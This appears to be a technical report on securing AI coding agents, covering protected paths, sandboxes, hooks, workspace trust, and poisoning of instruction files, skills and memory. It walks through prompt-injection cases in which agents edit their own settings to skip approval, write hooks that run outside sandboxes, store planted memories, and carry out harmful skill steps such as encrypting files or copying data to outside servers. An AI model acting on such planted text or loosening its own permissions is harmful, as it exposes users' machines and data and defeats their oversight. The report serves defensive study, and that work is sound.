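| Package-manager and build files | The package manager or build tool, on the developer's machine or a build server | At the next install, build or push |
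| Shell startup files | The command interpreter | When the developer next opens a terminal |
| Tool-server definitions | The harness or the editor | When a session starts or the definitions reload |
| The agent's own settings | The harness | When a session starts, or in some cases immediately |

A tool server is a separate program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a bug tracker. Its definition can include the command that starts it, so changing the definition can change which program runs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends checking tasks, hooks and tool-server commands, which it groups as "executable configuration", before trusting an unfamiliar project.

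The time between the write and its effect determines whether anyone can review the change first. A build file may not run until the next day. An editor that reloads its settings on every change leaves no time for review, and Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that, with automatic reloading on, an agent's changes might run before the user can look at them. Even a long delay doesn't help if the developer looks in the wrong place. Docker points out that Git hooks, which sit inside Git's own folder, don't appear when a developer asks Git to list changes, and it tells developers to check them separately.

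The programs that read these files also have different amounts of authority. Commands in a shell startup file run with the developer's full rights every time a terminal opens. A build server's configuration file takes effect on another machine, with access to whatever passwords and keys that server holds, so a sandbox on the developer's machine doesn't limit its effects there.

### Settings that govern the agent

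The agent's own settings files are a special case because they can hold the allow and deny rules that the harness enforces, the permission mode in which a session starts, and hooks for the harness to run. An agent that can edit these files can give itself new permissions with an ordinary write, whereas adding a right in the access matrix took a command with conditions attached.

GitHub Copilot had this weakness in 2025. Its agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, wrote each edit to disk before asking the user to keep or undo it, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, and VS Code reloads some settings files as soon as they change. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that the agent could edit a project's settings file so that its own tool calls no longer needed approval. A prompt injection could then run commands on the developer's machine without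 approval. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and a patch from Microsoft. VS Code also blocked the agent from editing files outside the project folder and began requiring confirmation for edits to sensitive files such as configuration.

The edit to the settings file took effect before anyone could answer the keep-or-undo question, because a program was already watching the file for changes. The question would have let a person stop an edit to a help page in time, since a help page does nothing until someone reads it.

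A downloaded project can also contain a hostile settings file, in which case the agent doesn't have to write anything. GitLab's advisory database describes a case in Claude Code, which used to read the permission mode from a project's settings file before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the workspace. A project could prevent the question from appearing by selecting bypass mode. Anthropic fixed the flaw and says that Claude Code now disregards a project's settings file if it selects bypass or auto mode, although users can still choose either mode in their personal settings.

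Cursor also limits what a project can decide. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, it combines sandbox settings from the user, the project and the company's administrators, then applies built-in security rules that the user's and project's files can't weaken.

Hooks in an agent's settings are also dangerous because of where they run. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a review of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group, found that hooks typically run outside the sandbox. A sandboxed agent could therefore get a command to run outside the sandbox by writing a hook. In the products Plaskett examined, the harness loaded hooks only at start-up, so a new hook would not run until the next session. That gives the developer some time to notice it, but the hook can also run long after the prompt injection that caused it.

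### Protected paths

The main repair is to put such files on a list of protected paths. In Claude Code, the harness checks for protected paths before it consults the allow rules in settings files. A developer may have a rule that allows every edit in the agent's configuration folder, but the rule doesn't approve those edits in advance. What happens next depends on the permission mode:

- **Manual and Accept edits** ask the user. For the agent's configuration folder, the user can also allow further edits until the session ends.
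- **Auto** sends the write to the reviewer model.
- **The mode for automated jobs** refuses the write, because no one is there to answer.
- **Bypass permissions** lets the write go ahead.

As of November 2026, Claude Code's list has ten named directories and nearly forty file names. It covers Git, two families of code editor, several package managers and build tools, shell startup files, tool-server definitions and the agent's own settings. It also includes the settings of a text-search program and of a tool that checks Python code for errors, though neither sounds like it would run someone else's commands.

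Other protected paths depend on the session. If a user starts Claude Code with a particular settings file, that file becomes protected. So does any folder of add-ons the user loads at start-up, because Claude Code reloads and runs their code when a file changes. Claude Code reads these files itself, so protecting them doesn't depend on a guess about which program will read them.

Codex has a much shorter list. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox makes three directories and all their contents read-only inside any folder the agent may write to. One is Git's folder and the other two hold files for agents. Cursor's list, with eleven patterns, is longer than Codex's but shorter than the first.

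| Product | What the list covers | What happens to a write |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | Git, editors, package managers, build tools, shells, tool servers, the agent's settings | Depends on the permission mode |
| Codex | Git's folder and two folders of agent files | The sandbox blocks it |
| Cursor | Editor settings, Git configuration and hooks, settings for Cursor and for Claude Code | The sandbox blocks it for commands, and the edit tool asks the user about configuration files |

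The length of a list of protected files is a poor measure of how much it protects. Codex's sandbox already confines writes to the project folder and temporary folders, so a developer's shell startup files are normally protected even if the list doesn't name them. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for another coding agent, lists them among the files that the agent is always blocked from writing to, along with Git hooks, remote-login settings and the settings that a company's administrators control.

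Git stores commits in the same folder as its hooks, so making the whole folder read-only also blocks commits. Codex does this, and a command that commits needs approval to run outside the sandbox. Zed, another code editor, does not let its agent even request write access to the folder, because the agent could then write hooks that run outside the sandbox. Cursor protects only the hooks and certain configuration files in the folder. This interferes less with everyday work, but it relies on Cursor to identify every file that needs protection.

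Cursor's sandbox did not properly protect some Git settings, including hooks, until version 2.5, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could write to these settings, and Git would then automatically run the resulting commands outside the sandbox, without the user approving or clicking anything.

All three products also have a setting that removes most of the protection. Claude Code has bypass mode, Codex has full access, and Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Run Everything, in which every tool call runs without a prompt or a sandbox. Anthropic says bypass mode is only for isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the user's machine. Many Claude Code sessions used to start in bypass mode, so the protection for protected paths probably didn't apply to a good deal of real use.

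### Checking a path and enforcing a boundary

A vendor can protect a path by having the harness check the path in a tool call against a list of protected paths, or by having the operating system refuse the write when a program attempts it.

The first works well for an agent's edit tool, because the tool call specifies which file to change. It is harder to apply to shell commands, because the harness receives a line of text and has to predict which files will be written by the command and any other programs it may start. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code's file tools and shell commands reach the same files by separate routes, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Microsoft similarly says that requiring approval for sensitive edits in VS Code does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

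Even with the edit tool, the path in the tool call may not identify the file that will change. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, so one file can have several paths. NIST's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that before version 2.1.7, Claude Code could read a file through a link even if the user had forbidden it to read that file. A check on writes also has this problem. Claude Code now follows links before deciding. If an unprotected path leads to a protected file, it asks the user, even in auto mode, where the reviewer model would otherwise decide.

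Path checks also have to recognise different spellings of the same name. Plaskett found that researchers had reported many flaws of this general type, where a product's path check failed to recognise a sensitive file it was meant to protect. The review lists five examples that Cursor has since fixed, two of which involved the way Windows interprets file names. Each fix improves the check, but the harness still has to predict how the operating system will interpret a path.

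With a sandbox, the operating system decides whether a command may write to a file. Before the command starts, the harness specifies where the command may not write. Each time a program tries to open a file for writing, the kernel resolves the path to an actual file and then checks whether the write is allowed. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. On a Mac, Codex and Cursor both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap and a filter on system calls. In Codex's newer permission profiles, OpenAI defines read-only access to a path to mean that a command cannot create, change, rename or delete anything under it.

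However, a sandbox protects only against the programs inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when a user turns it on, it applies only to shell commands, while the built-in file tools still follow permission rules. Path checks and sandboxes therefore cover different routes to the same file, and a product needs both. Plaskett found that the three products check paths and, when the sandbox is on, keep configuration files read-only inside an otherwise writable project.

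A sandbox can also fail because it was given the wrong limits, even when the kernel enforces them correctly. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox did not protect one of the agent's settings files if the file did not exist when the session started. Hostile code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks to it. When the user restarted Claude Code, those hooks ran with the user's normal rights, outside any sandbox (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25725*, 2026).

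### Keeping up with new readers

Checking a file's path against a list of protected paths takes almost no time and doesn't require a second model. The result is also predictable, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has just read, and a developer can look up the list in advance. If the list contains mostly files that agents seldom need to change, it should produce few permission prompts.

Rare prompts may get more attention than frequent ones, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. That favours designs such as Codex's, which refuse the write by default. A developer can still approve an exception without thinking, but the protection doesn't depend on someone reading every request.

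The main weakness of a list is that it covers only tools its authors know about. Claude Code's list contains four spellings of the settings file name for a single hook manager, which suggests that covering even one tool takes a lot of detail. A company may also have internal tools that no agent vendor knows about. Codex's permission profiles let users make additional paths read-only, but this helps only if users know which files their tools act on.

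The list can go out of date when another program starts reading a file, even if the file hasn't changed. Cursor, for example, began running hooks from Claude Code's settings files. Before version 3.0.0, it could run them without separately asking the user, according to Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026). A hostile project, or an agent inside Cursor's sandbox, could supply such a file, and its commands would run with the user's rights when the agent finished its turn. The vulnerability had a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

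The file's format and purpose had not changed. It still contained commands for Claude Code, but Cursor would now run them too. Judging the file only as Claude Code configuration would have missed this. Pillar Security's *the hook was already in the workspace* suggests testing whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust and execute the file. That is a better test than whether the agent may write the file, but a harness rarely has the information to apply it. Cursor's current list does include Claude Code's settings files.

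Source code and tests can't go on a list of protected files, since changing them is the agent's job. Docker recommends treating an agent's changes like those of an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before running anything the agent has touched. This is sound advice, but many developers use an agent so that it can edit the code, run the tests and try again without waiting for a person.

Claude Code has an additional check for some of these changes. In auto mode, the reviewer model by default blocks a commit or push if the change would send secrets outside the repository when it runs, or would expose more of a project when the software is released. The block applies whether or not the push starts the build server. To override it, the user has to state what the change will do when it runs; approving the commit is not enough. The check directly evaluates deferred execution, just before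 the change reaches the program that will read it. However, it covers only certain kinds of harm, and a model can misjudge what a script will do. It also comes too late if a program on the developer's own machine acts on the file before any commit.

Another option is to reverse the list, so that everything is read-only except the places a task requires. Codex's profiles make this possible, because a rule for a specific folder overrides a rule for the whole project. An agent that is only correcting documentation could have write access to just the documentation folder. If a new tool then started reading some other file, it would make no difference, because the agent couldn't write to that file. Someone still has to choose the folders for each task, and for general programming those folders would usually include the source code, which brings back the original problem.

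Defenders of protected paths can reply that nobody has promised complete coverage. Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Anthropic says that a related check in Claude Code, which looks for commands that would delete important folders, can miss some commands and does not replace an operating-system control such as a sandbox. Defenders can argue that a list of common files is worth having because it prevents common accidents, and that other layers are meant to catch what it misses.

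This reply is persuasive for accidents, because an agent that damages a configuration file by mistake is most likely to damage a well-known one. But an attacker has a reason to search for files that the list omits, and can read the same public documentation as everyone else. The layers are also less independent than they might seem. If the path check and the sandbox both rely on the vendor's knowledge of which files are dangerous, both can miss a file the vendor doesn't know about. Confining writes to a small part of the machine and having a developer review everything the agent changed don't depend on that knowledge.

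## Instruction files, skills and memory entries

Git and package managers act on files with known names and formats, so a vendor can at least try to list those files. A language model can act on any sentence in its context window, the text it receives with each request. That text includes the user's latest message and text the harness adds from previously saved instruction files, skills and memory entries. Anyone who can influence the saved text can influence later sessions, which may have access to different files, accounts and tools.

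### How saved text reaches the model

Claude Code starts every session with an empty context window. According to Anthropic, it looks for instruction files in the current folder and every folder above it, and joins them instead of letting one override another. A company can supply an instruction file for all its machines, a user can keep a personal one, and a team can share one with its project. The model receives the combined text as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the session's standing instructions. Files in subfolders load when the agent first works with something there. If a conversation grows too long and the harness condenses it, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so a rule in that file can outlast one that the user only typed into the chat.

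A skill is a folder with a main file of task instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, describe how it loads in stages:

1. The harness puts the skill's name, location and short description into the system prompt.
2. The model decides whether the skill would help with the current task.
3. If so, the agent opens the full instructions and may run the scripts that come with them.

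Users can write their own skills but more often install other people's. Marketplaces now offer more than a million skills, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

Memory entries are notes that the agent, or a program working alongside it, writes for later sessions. Claude Code saves four kinds: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, decisions and deadlines in the project, and places to find outside information. It loads an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every session and opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

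| Text | Usual writer | When the model receives it | How long it lasts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Instruction file | The user, a team or a company | At the start of a session, or when the agent works in a subfolder | Until someone changes or deletes it |
| Skill | An outside developer | The description at the start, the rest when the model chooses the skill | Until the user removes it |
| Memory entry (Claude Code) | The agent | The index at the start, detailed notes on demand | Until the user or the agent edits or deletes it |

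Other people can influence what instruction files, skills and memory entries contain. In a shared project, an instruction file can contain text from anyone whose changes the team accepts. The content of a memory entry can come from any web page, email or file the agent has read.

### Text that a model may or may not obey

A build server that accepts only a version number can reject everything else, but a model can read and respond to any text, so it has no equivalent set of invalid inputs. Many defences against prompt injection try to make up for this by marking some text as data and telling or training the model not to follow instructions in it. Schmotz and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit skills, which consist entirely of instructions. The harness would need to determine which instructions are bad, and that can depend on circumstances. In one of their examples, a skill for making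 presentations includes a step that copies each finished document to a backup server. Whether that step is good practice or theft depends on whether the company or a stranger owns the server.

Models also don't follow instructions every time. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that instructions "aren't enforcement". Pirch and colleagues add that a skill only describes how to reach a goal. The model chooses the tool calls as it works, so the same skill can produce different calls depending on the task, the model and the rest of the context. The model may therefore fail to follow a developer's rule against uploading files, or an attacker's instruction to upload them. But an attacker who saves the instruction once gets another chance in every later session that loads it.

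A note can cause trouble without any attacker. Suppose a project's test server is down for a week, and the developer tells the agent to send new versions straight to the live server. The agent records this instruction in a note, which is accurate at the time but leaves out the reason and the time limit. A month later, another session loads the note and treats the temporary workaround as a standing instruction. Claude Code's project notes seem especially prone to this, since they record decisions and deadlines that the agent can't work out from the code.

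Saving a note can also hide where the information came from. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the claim as a user preference and leak every invoice from then on, even after the email has left the context window. In Miller's terms, the sender has gained part of the authority of every session that loads the note.

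### How often planted memories work

Researchers call this memory poisoning. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, showed that an attacker could control an agent's later actions by planting a false record in its long-term memory. In MINJA, which followed in 2025, the attacker only sends requests to the agent, which stores the harmful records itself. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers reported that the agent stored these records more than 95% of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The paper criticises the test conditions as largely idealised. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that early attacks like these assumed direct access to the memory or the agent, and an outsider would need the user's login to get it.

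*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less access. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read, and could not see the user's memories or take part in any conversation. The researchers used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change the assistant's opinions or manner, and in the other 200 it was meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it sends files. The researchers then ran an automated search for a reusable piece of text that would make the assistant store such memories.

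To succeed, the attack has to pass three stages. The assistant must store the memory, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. If each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before, the overall rate is their product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

When a separate program decided what to store, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest storage rate for memories aimed at an agent's actions, at 5.5%. If the later request was on a related topic, the stored memory was retrieved 94% of the time, and the model acted on it in 60% of those cases. Multiplying these three rates gives an overall rate of about 3%. Across the six models, the overall rate ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and never exceeded 5% for unrelated ones.

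The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 60% to 89%, applies only after a session has retrieved the memory. Sonnet resisted mainly by not storing the false memories. Once one was in its context, it usually complied, so storage looks like the best stage at which to stop an attack.

Whether a false memory gets stored depends on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way OpenAI does, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the results show that they carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

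The researchers then tested four defences that change what the model reads. The first adds a warning not to form memories from outside material, and the second uses an automated search to improve the warning's wording. The third puts markers around outside text and adds a strict reminder, and the fourth combines markers with the simple warning. The table gives the highest rate at which any of the six models stored memories aimed at an agent's actions, when the model managed its own memory.

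| Defence | Original attack | Attack redesigned around the defence |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| None | 97.0% | Not applicable |
| Simple warning | 83.5% | 74.5% |
| Improved warning | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Markers around outside text | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| Markers and simple warning | 28.0% | 14.5% |

The improved warning nearly eliminated the original attack but was much less effective on Kimi K2.6 once the attacker could plan around it. Results also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the redesigned attack's action memories under any of these defences, so a vendor that tested only those two could easily conclude that a simple warning was enough. A fifth defence uses another model to scan documents and remove planted text before the assistant reads them. The best scanner detected that text very accurately.

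### What happens to a planted note over time

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one later conversation at a time, whereas Yang and colleagues followed an agent through a long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task was a new session, and one of five open-source memory systems carried information between sessions. The researchers added a hostile text to a single tool result in the first task and did not interfere again. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, that text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When they tailored the text to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

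Much of the difference came from how each system stores and finds information. Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, kept some form of the untailored text in 61% of runs, while the other four systems kept it in nearly all. But Graphiti, one of those four, returns relationships between facts instead of whole records, so the text came back in only a third of later tasks. *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, likewise found that memories stored as intact records were the most vulnerable, while summaries and extracted facts weakened the hostile content. It also found more corruption when the content came through tools or other agents than from the user.

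These findings suggest that storing outside text word for word carries a particular risk. They aren't a reason to choose a memory system simply because it loses information, since it could lose useful notes in the same way.

The planted instruction also spread in all five systems. When an agent retrieved and followed it, the memory system could record what the agent had done in a new entry that contained the same instruction. Deleting the original entry might therefore leave copies that would look like records of the agent's own work.

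In another test, the memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations before the tasks began. This weakened the attack, which never affected a later task with the Letta system. With Memora, the agent followed the planted instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but the attack still affected 45% of runs because each run contained many tasks. A note that rarely works can still do harm if it stays in memory long enough. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

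### Poisoned skills

Schmotz and colleagues built 202 test cases by inserting harmful instructions into 23 otherwise useful skills, and ran them in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as encrypting a user's files and deleting the originals. The rate at which agents carried out these instructions in a single attempt ranged from 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

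Other instructions, like the backup step, were ambiguous. With no policy to settle them, the agents followed these instructions 41% to 79% of the time. The researchers treat these results cautiously, because an agent that refuses every unusual step in a skill isn't very useful. When the researchers added a company rule forbidding the action, most agents followed the harmful instruction less often, but some attacks still succeeded.

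Ambiguous attacks succeeded more often when the harmful action was in a script that the skill referred to (72%) than when it was written out in the instructions (54%). The agent often ran the script without reading it first. Because a skill can contain both text for a model and code for an interpreter, checking only one can miss an attack in the other.

### Recommendations planted by companies

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but Microsoft (2026) found attempts in ordinary use. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products. Their industries included health, finance and legal services.

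The companies typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available and marketed as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. The report therefore doesn't establish how many users received biased advice, but it does show that planting memories appeals to ordinary marketers as well as criminals and takes no technical skill. Because the sample covered only links in email, it gives little indication of how common these buttons are on the web.

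Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

### Should an agent ask before saving a note?

Claude Code keeps its memory notes in its own configuration folder, which is a protected path. Anthropic exempts notes that the agent or its subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) write in Markdown, a plain-text format, so the protected-path rules don't require the agent to ask before saving them. The exemption doesn't apply in sessions that the user starts in a special restricted mode.

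There are good practical reasons for this. The agent decides what to remember, and a prompt for each note would interrupt the user to ask whether a sentence will be useful in some future session, which is hard to judge. In the mode for automated jobs, where Claude Code refuses writes to protected paths, the agent would be unable to save any notes.

People would probably also stop reading these prompts, as many did with Claude Code's ordinary ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. A line of harmless-looking text is also harder to judge than a dangerous command.

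The exception is also limited. It covers text notes, not settings or hooks, and no note can override a deny rule.

However, a saved note can influence every later session in the project, including those in which the user has given the agent more access. The model that decides to save it may also have just been misled by a hostile page. If storage is the best stage at which to stop an attack, these are reasons to keep an outside check there.

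Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until someone removes them. A developer who finds a strange note in one of these files months later may have no way to learn what the agent was reading when it wrote the note.

Codex's memory was off by default as of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. When a user turns it on, a background process waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then uses a model to extract anything worth keeping. Codex does not prompt the user for each note either, but it limits which conversations can produce notes. Users can exclude a conversation, and a setting excludes all conversations that used web searches or outside tools.

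Pulipaka and colleagues' results give some support to separating memory from the main model. When a separate program managed the memory, the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored harmful action memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. However, they didn't test Codex's version, and nearly half of the attacks still led to a stored memory. The setting that excludes outside material is more direct, but it rules out many useful sessions because they involve a web search. It may also miss hostile text in the files of a downloaded project.

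OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional preview feature that builds Codex memories from screenshots, which OpenAI warns increases the risk of prompt injection. While the feature is running, it deletes screenshots after six hours but keeps the memories. Deleting the screenshots protects privacy but removes the means of checking what a memory was based on.

Claude Code seems right not to ask about every note, but an exception that depends only on the folder and file type is too broad. A harness could save notes freely while the agent has read only the user's messages and the team's own code, and hold back any notes written after it has read outside material. The user could review these in a batch, perhaps once a week. Until then the agent would lack a few useful notes, and vendors would have to measure how much that matters.

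### Checking memory before it is used again

The most common protection is to show users what the agent has stored. Claude Code displays a short message when it saves or recalls notes, and users can open, edit or delete the notes as plain text. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, and Microsoft advises users to check them and to clear them after clicking a doubtful link. Microsoft also concedes that users may not notice a problem or know how to check for one. Users who do check may still miss a bad entry, because a planted note calling some company a reliable source looks much like a real preference.

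A record of where each note came from would make that easier. Claude Code records when it wrote a note and which of the four kinds it belongs to, but the kind describes the note's subject, not its source. Codex stores supporting evidence from earlier conversations alongside its memories. *MemPoison* suggests that even a rough record of the channel would be useful, since tool results and other agents were riskier than the user. But the marketing buttons put the company's text into the user's own message, so a record that distinguished only between the user and outsiders would attribute that text to the user. Integrity labels go further because the harness can enforce them.

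Vendors also advise keeping notes separate from rules. OpenAI tells teams to put required guidance in AGENTS.md or project documents and to treat memory as a convenience. Anthropic recommends using settings for anything the harness must enforce and instruction files for behavioural guidance. The separation helps people, who can review a short list of rules more carefully than a growing collection of notes, but it has less effect on the model, which receives both as text.

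In Claude Code's auto mode, an instruction file also affects the reviewer model, which decides whether the agent's actions are safe. The reviewer reads the project's CLAUDE.md file along with the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness leaves out tool results so that hostile text in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly, but if someone copies a sentence from the page into CLAUDE.md, the reviewer will read it. Changes to an instruction file therefore deserve closer review than changes to an ordinary note.

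An expiry date would have prevented the mistake with the live server. Claude Code's notes don't expire, though their recorded times help the user and the model judge whether they are out of date. Expiry might also limit attacks, but the evidence is mixed. In the longest runs by Yang and colleagues, the influence of a planted instruction faded over time in four of the five memory systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks after more than thirty sessions. If an agent follows an old note and records what it did, the new entry gets a new date, so a better rule would give each copy the expiry date of the note it came from. This again requires a record of sources.

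The remaining approach is to review text before a model uses it. When a project's instruction file pulls in files from outside the project folder, Claude Code lists them in a one-time prompt where the user chooses whether to load them. Claude Code can also audit instruction files and skills for outdated or contradictory content, and it proposes edits without making them. The audit is useful against honest mistakes like the live-server note, but Anthropic doesn't present it as a way to detect attacks.

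Some scanners are built specifically for skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, and concluded that a detector has to consider a skill's task, code and instructions together. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that scanners that look for fixed patterns caught only 21% to 35% of most prompt-injection and agent-control attacks in this collection, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%.

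A skill screener needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. When Schmotz and colleagues asked language models to screen skills, the models recognised most of the poisoned ones but also rejected 1% to 12% of the clean ones. In a marketplace with a million skills, nearly all of them harmless, that would mean 10,000 to 120,000 false alarms. A user deciding whether to install one skill can accept this error rate much more easily than a marketplace can. Most of the models also kept rejecting a suspicious step after the researchers told them the company had approved it.

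Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted, giving it only the access its task needs, and requiring separate authorisation for actions that affect the outside world. These measures don't depend on detecting malicious instructions. If an agent making a presentation has no network access, it can't send the slides to a stranger, even if the skill contains an instruction to do so.

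## Workspace trust

A project downloaded from the internet can contain editor settings, hooks, instruction files and skills, all written by strangers. Workspace trust covers them all with a single decision. Until the developer trusts the folder, the editor or agent disables features that could run the project's code or follow its instructions. VS Code has worked this way since 2021, and several coding agents now have their own versions.

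### What happens when a folder opens

VS Code keeps a list of trusted folders. When a developer opens a project folder, VS Code checks whether that folder or any folder above it is on the list. If so, everything starts normally. If not, the project opens in Restricted Mode, where the developer can read and edit every file but VS Code limits anything that might run code from the project. A banner across the top links to a page where the developer can trust the folder, which adds it and all its subfolders to the list.

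The table follows VS Code's documentation, which gives a reason for each restriction.

| Feature | Why the project could misuse it | In Restricted Mode |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| AI agents | Any file the model reads could contain a prompt injection | Off |
| Terminal | The command interpreter may act on files in the folder | Blocked unless the user has changed a setting |
| Tasks | The project chooses which scripts and programs they run | Blocked |
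| Debugging | Starting a debugging session can start other programs | Blocked |
| Project settings | Some settings name a program for the editor to run | VS Code ignores the risky ones |
| Extensions | These add-ons run code and may act on the project's settings | Off or limited, unless the extension supports Restricted Mode |

If the user tries to open a terminal, run a task or start debugging, VS Code again shows the prompt to trust the folder. VS Code has a separate window for agents, but the same trust decision applies there, so agents can't run in an untrusted folder from either window.

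An extension's author can declare that it works fully, partly or not at all in Restricted Mode. The built-in PHP extension, for example, keeps working but ignores the project's setting for which program checks PHP code. If the author has declared nothing, the extension stays off unless the user overrides this. Restricted Mode relies on extensions to comply, and the documentation warns that a malicious one can ignore it and run code anyway. Linux similarly relies on interpreters to perform the kernel's script check themselves.

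A window can also hold several folders. If a user adds a new folder to a trusted group and declines to trust that folder, the whole group switches to Restricted Mode.

### Why one question replaced many

Before 2021, VS Code's developers added a separate warning for each risky feature. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, warned that opening a visualisation could run JavaScript embedded in the document. ESLint, which checks JavaScript for errors, ran as soon as a project loaded. Its warning was the first in VS Code to block the window until the user answered.

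In the blog post *Workspace Trust*, Chris Dias (2021) of the VS Code team called this approach a "losing battle". Users kept getting slightly different warnings, none of which covered the whole project. Whenever someone found a new way for a project to run code, the team had to add another warning. The features that ran the code worked as designed, and developers found them useful in legitimate projects. The team therefore created a single trust decision that the editor and its extensions could share.

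The first version was meant to be unobtrusive. A folder opened in Restricted Mode, ideally without the user noticing, and VS Code asked about trust only when a feature needed it. Until then, a passive notification let users grant trust whenever they liked, and the team tried marking the settings icon or adding a new security icon to draw attention to it. This went badly in testing:

- People ignored the notification and did not notice the icons.
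- Usage data showed that very few people granted trust through the notification.
- In user studies, people thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it.

Dias gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it is hard to judge how large these effects were. The last result is easy to believe, though, because a feature disabled by a security rule looks much like a broken one.

The released version showed the question immediately, in a dialog that blocked the window. To reduce interruptions, the dialog also let users trust the parent folder, since interviews had shown that developers generally keep their code in one main folder that they consider safe. Users still complained about the dialog's size and how often it appeared. Dias had turned it off on his own computer. He kept trusted code in one folder, let everything else open in Restricted Mode, and trusted individual projects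 when he needed to.

### Who is responsible for a bad answer?

In January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs reported that attackers were sending developers hostile projects, often as part of a supposed job application. If the developer told VS Code to trust the project's folder, it automatically processed the project's tasks file, which could run commands on the developer's machine. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, in Visual Studio Magazine, summarises the 301-comment discussion that followed on Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

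Daniel Imms, a VS Code developer, defended the existing design. He wrote that VS Code gave a strongly worded warning, that anyone unsure could use Restricted Mode, and that at some point "it's really on the user to not dismiss the giant modal security warning". He added that turning off automatic tasks would still leave users vulnerable if they trusted a hostile project.

Critics argued that many people would click through the warning without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years without learning exactly what Restricted Mode meant. Another thought the warning that some features "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. Imms replied that "may" was accurate, because the editor can't determine what every extension will do, and that the team had left out technical detail to keep the decision simple.

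He accepted some of the criticism. People often open a folder just to read a log or make one quick change, and he suggested that VS Code should open temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking. But he doubted VS Code would ever open every new folder that way, because the change would be large and confuse users further.

VS Code made that change five months later. VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), published on 4 February, turned automatic tasks off by default, as Imms had said the team planned to do. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), dated 24 June, removed the opening dialog. New folders now open in Restricted Mode with only the banner, although users can bring the dialog back. The June release also removed the trust settings page's button for trusting the parent folder, because it looked like the ordinary Trust button and was easy to press by mistake.

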